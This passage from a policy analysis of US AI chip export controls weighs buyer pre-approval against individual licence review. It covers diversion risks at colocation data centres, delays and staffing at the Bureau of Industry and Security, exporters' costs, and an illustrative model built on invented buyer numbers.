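Chips could pass all these checks while a company from a restricted country uses them from abroad. Industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The chips at such a site may never have moved, in which case their location checks would be correct.

Finding the user is particularly difficult in colocation, where a landlord provides the building and power and tenants bring their own servers. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) quotes an analyst saying that these landlords may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. Most operators also have confidentiality agreements with their clients. An inspector would have to ask the tenant for its customer records.

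Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some customer information and limits Chinese business to 49% of their services. A percentage is a weak limit at a large provider. If a partner has 20,000 H100s, 49% is 9,800 chips, or about 155 million TPP, nearly 13 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing cloud providers' allocation logs, bills and usage data to work out how much computing each customer has done. Providers would report the totals twice a year. The paper predates the November 2026 rule, and these totals would not show whether a customer had briefly exceeded that rule's threshold. The audit would also have to record the most computing power each customer could use at once.

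The auditor would still depend on the provider's customer checks to connect an account to its real owner. But a chip register could help the auditor find the right records by listing, for each server, the server's owner, the building it is in and the company that controls the logins. Officials would then know whom to ask for the users' names.

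## Does pre-approval save effort without letting more chips be diverted?

Registers, customer checks and inspections all need staff, and BIS already struggles to keep up with licence applications. If officials vetted each regular buyer once, they could spend more time on buyers they have doubts about. How much this would help depends on why licences take so long and how many buyers who would divert chips each kind of review would catch.

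### The queue at BIS

BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in fiscal year 2023, 53% more than in 2013, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office. Its licensing unit had 217 funded posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, so applications per post rose from about 114 in 2013 to about 174 in 2023, although not everyone in the unit reviews applications. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it would need.

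In 2025 BIS processed only about 30,500 applications but took an average of 62 days on each, up from 38 in 2023. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed the bureau's current leadership and the loss of staff (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, found that nearly a fifth of the licensing unit's employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers.

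Staff losses can't explain all of the delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the slowdown came before the Trump administration took office. Even if BIS replaced nobody who left, the remaining staff had about 170 applications each in 2025, about the same as in 2023.

Bloomberg's sources described two other causes. Licensing officers had to suspend processing for months in early 2025, and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and attributed the fall in processed licences partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications. Pre-approval would not speed up licensing if senior officials insisted on reviewing every case instead of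 deciding once per buyer.

BIS has even fewer people who can visit buyers. It had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, and dozens of countries had none, according to a legislative text on the House Rules Committee (2026) website. By July 2026 there were 25 overseas enforcement posts, and Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress for 65. In the United States, each enforcement agent had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

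In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, but only 54 came before shipment, or roughly one for every 565 applications. Individual review therefore usually means reading documents and checking names against intelligence. If BIS vetted 100 important buyers in advance, it could visit many of them before approving them.

The 2027 budget request would more than double BIS's enforcement posts, from 299 to 669. It would also add 38 posts on the licensing side, but these are for engineers and technical experts who would support enforcement. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* criticises BIS's statement for not addressing the licensing and guidance infrastructure that exporters depend on. The extra money therefore probably won't shorten the licensing queue much.

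### What waiting costs exporters

Exporters report much longer waits than the official average. CSIS, a Washington think tank, surveyed them in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* and received 31 substantive responses, mostly from large semiconductor firms. More than half of those who answered the question about review times reported an average of over 180 days. The median was 210 days for firms that mainly export to China and 135 for the others.

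Some of the gap may come from how BIS calculates its average. The official figure covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so one that has waited a year doesn't count until BIS decides it. CSIS also distributed its survey through industry associations and warns that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

Among firms that gave CSIS a figure, 76% had more than $10 million of exports waiting for a decision. Across the survey, 54% had lost business because of delays, 42% had paid to hold stock and 35% had paid legal or consulting fees. Some had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out the status of their applications.

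The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, also surveyed 31 companies. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 31% had licences pending for one to two years and 36% had lost at least tens of millions of dollars. The council's members want easier trade with China, and much of what they lost may be sales that officials meant to prevent. A delay in selling to a Chinese chipmaker, for example, is a weaker argument for pre-approval than a delay in selling to a Japanese hospital.

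A rough calculation gives the cost of a delay on AI chips. Suppose a supplier holds 1,000 finished chips, worth $30,000 each, while it waits for a licence. If its money costs 10% a year, a 62-day wait costs:

$30 million × 10% × 62 ÷ 365 ≈ $510,000

That is 1.7% of the order. At 210 days the cost is about $1.7 million, or nearly 6%, and by then the buyer may want a newer chip or have a finished building sitting empty. Pre-approval would let the buyer schedule deliveries alongside construction, which might be worth more than the interest saved.

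### Does removing reviews save work?

The best direct evidence comes from defence-related goods. In 2024 BIS eased licensing requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom. Licence applications for the two countries fell by about 50% in the first three months of 2025 from a year earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). The comparison covers only one quarter. BIS also removed requirements for two close allies instead of vetting buyers, and vetting would use up some of the time saved.

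Most reviews also end without a refusal. Marine Link reports that BIS approved 85% of applications in fiscal year 2023 and denied 2%. Reviews can still be useful when few applications are denied, because the prospect of a review may deter some smugglers from applying, and officials can attach conditions to the licences they approve.

Individual review isn't necessarily thorough, either. BIS shares licence applications with the Defense, Energy and State Departments, but GAO found that relevant information was scattered across several systems. BIS's background reports on foreign buyers were on a classified site that few people at the other departments could use, and Energy officials did not always know that a report existed. Sometimes reviewers recommended refusing a licence just to start the dispute procedure, which gave them access to more information.

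Pre-approval would give the departments a reason to assemble one good file on each buyer and keep it up to date, but they could also do this for individual licences, which would make every later application quicker. On Britain's newer system, the share of individual licence applications closed within 20 working days rose from 63% in the last quarter of 2025 to 66% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the UK Government. A government may therefore be able to shorten its queue while still being able to review each sale.

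Suppliers to pre-approved buyers would also have a reason to keep good records, as users of British general licences do, but that reason would be weaker if officials rarely checked the records.

### Who gains and who loses?

Chip makers have complained most about delay. The Semiconductor Industry Association told the Commerce Department that licences for allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025. A person familiar with the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that chips for allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the end user is on a blacklist. If that is right, at least some of the slow cases were not routine.

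CSIS proposes letting career staff decide low-risk cases so that senior officials can concentrate on sensitive ones. This has much the same purpose as pre-approval but keeps a review of each sale. A White House spokesman, by contrast, defended closer control and said the days of "rubberstamping" were over. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, prefers confidential case-by-case requirements to the AI Diffusion Rule's national limits. The agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE include such requirements.

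The administration has not applied a consistent principle. In its annual report, BIS describes the licence-free supply of equipment to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip plants in China as a loophole that it closed. Yet in 2026 BIS let G42 and eight American companies receive AI chips in the UAE without individual licences. Warren criticises both BIS's slow licensing and G42's access, citing concerns that technology in the UAE could reach China. These criticisms are compatible if BIS has enough staff to review sensitive buyers properly.

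Large American cloud companies benefit most from the current exemptions, because they can keep building in the UAE and Southeast Asia while many local competitors wait for licences. Foreign companies also complained of unequal treatment under the AI Diffusion Rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) warned that companies from countries outside the closest allies would be significantly disadvantaged unless they won approved status. An approved company could have received more than six times the computing power allotted to its whole country.

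The cost of qualifying also favours large companies. If guards, audits and legal advice cost $1 million, that is 10% of a $10 million chip order but 0.1% of a $1 billion one. Individual licensing also favours them, because a small exporter is less likely to be able to afford a well-connected lawyer to chase its application. Shared auditors and a simpler route for data centres without tenants would reduce small companies' disadvantage under pre-approval.

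Host governments want different things. The UAE negotiated an agreement that helps its companies obtain chips, while Malaysia has asked Washington for the names of buyers so that it can monitor the chips itself. A list of pre-approved buyers that the United States shared with host governments would suit Malaysia better than one that only exempted them from needing American licences.

Buyers may also turn to suppliers in other countries. In the CSIS survey, 88% of respondents said that foreign competitors made comparable products. The respondents exported many kinds of technology, so the figure does not show how easily a data centre could replace Nvidia's best chips. But American AI companies resist broad controls, and the Tom's Hardware article *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* attributes the withdrawal of the March 2026 draft to their opposition.

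### One hundred invented buyers

All the numbers in this comparison, including the hours, are invented to show how the two systems behave under different assumptions. They are not estimates of how well BIS performs.

Suppose 100 buyers each place ten orders in a year, and two of the buyers plan to divert everything they receive. Officials want to stop those two buyers' 20 orders without delaying the other 980.

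Under individual review, officials spend four hours on each order, or 4,000 hours in total. Each review has a 20% chance of exposing a bad buyer, and BIS then refuses that buyer's current and later orders. If every review is a fresh chance, the expected number of bad orders that ship is:

2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 7.1

If reviewers see the same forged ownership documents each time and repeat the first decision, the expected number is much higher:

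20 × 0.8 = 16

Under pre-approval, officials spend 20 hours vetting each buyer, or 2,000 hours in total. A later check takes ten hours and has a 50% chance of exposing a bad buyer that passed the vetting. The last three columns show how many bad orders ship if vetting catches 80%, 50% or 20% of bad buyers:

| Later checks on each buyer | Total hours | Vetting catches 80% | Vetting catches 50% | Vetting catches 20% |
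|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| After every five orders | 4,000 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| After every two orders | 7,000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

Pre-approval with checks after every five orders takes as many hours as individual review. It lets through fewer bad orders than the 7.1 above if vetting catches more than about 52% of bad buyers. Without the later checks, pre-approval takes half as many hours, but vetting has to catch more than 64% of bad buyers to let through fewer than 7.1 bad orders.

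These break-even points depend heavily on how often individual review exposes a bad buyer. If each review had a 50% chance of doing so, two bad orders would ship, and vetting with checks after every five orders would have to catch about 87% of bad buyers to do better. If each review had a 10% chance, nearly 12 bad orders would ship, and vetting would have to catch only 22% of bad buyers.

Frequent checks make pre-approval safer but can use up all the time it saves. Officials could instead check only the ten riskiest buyers after every two orders, which would take 2,500 hours in total. This would work well if both bad buyers were among the ten, but would achieve nothing if neither was.

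Pre-approval does worst when a buyer changes after being vetted. Suppose both bad buyers were honest until new owners took over just after the check on their fifth order. All ten remaining orders would ship before the next check, however good the original vetting was. Under individual review, with a 20% chance of catching the buyer at each order, about 5.4 would ship. Requiring buyers to report new owners would help only if the new owners complied.

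If officials also wrongly refuse 2% of honest applicants, individual review blocks about 20 of the 980 honest orders. Pre-approval blocks about the same number, but they all belong to two companies, which would need a way to appeal or apply for individual licences.

Individual review probably falls between the two cases above. Reviewers may receive new intelligence between orders, but much of the paperwork will be the same. BIS's annual report gives no detection rate for its reviews, so it doesn't show where the bureau belongs in the table. Sending test companies with false owners through both systems would provide better evidence.

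The comparison also treats all orders as equal, but a real buyer might order 200 chips in January and 20,000 in March. Officials could limit the damage by capping each approval and checking the buyer again after a set amount of aggregate TPP had arrived. Checking every six months instead would do little about a buyer that took its whole year's supply in one week.

### Have approved companies abused their status?

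The evidence from other controlled goods is only indirect. BIS investigations led to the convictions of 65 people and companies in fiscal year 2025, but that total does not show how many had misused a general licence or approved status. The cases include firearms for Mexico, aircraft parts for a sanctioned party in Venezuela and a precision grinding machine for Russia. People who smuggle such goods often have no reason to seek approval.

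The British audit results do not separate paperwork failures from diversion. The US State Department's monitoring of defence exports comes closer to measuring misuse. Fewer than a third of the cases the department closed in fiscal year 2025 had unfavourable results, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The department chooses cases partly by risk and includes checks made before shipment, so this doesn't mean that buyers diverted close to a third of the goods.

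There is better evidence that a good reputation is not enough to ensure compliance. Cadence Design Systems, the software exporter in the $140 million resolution of July 2025, paid $95 million of that to BIS for sales to Chinese parties on the Entity List. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, a leading maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, for exports to another listed party. Kessler also cited a $36 million settlement in a case involving Bosch, over microelectronics and automotive software that reached a listed company. All three are established companies that an official might have considered safe. These cases concern sellers, not pre-approved recipients, but they are a reason to keep checking well-known companies after approving them.

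The closest precedent for pre-approved data centres is the validated end-user status held by chip plants in China. When BIS revoked that status for Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel's former operation, it did not accuse them of diverting equipment. This is mildly encouraging about pre-approval, but a data centre can sell some of its servers or rent them to the wrong tenant much more easily than a chip plant can misuse an etching machine.
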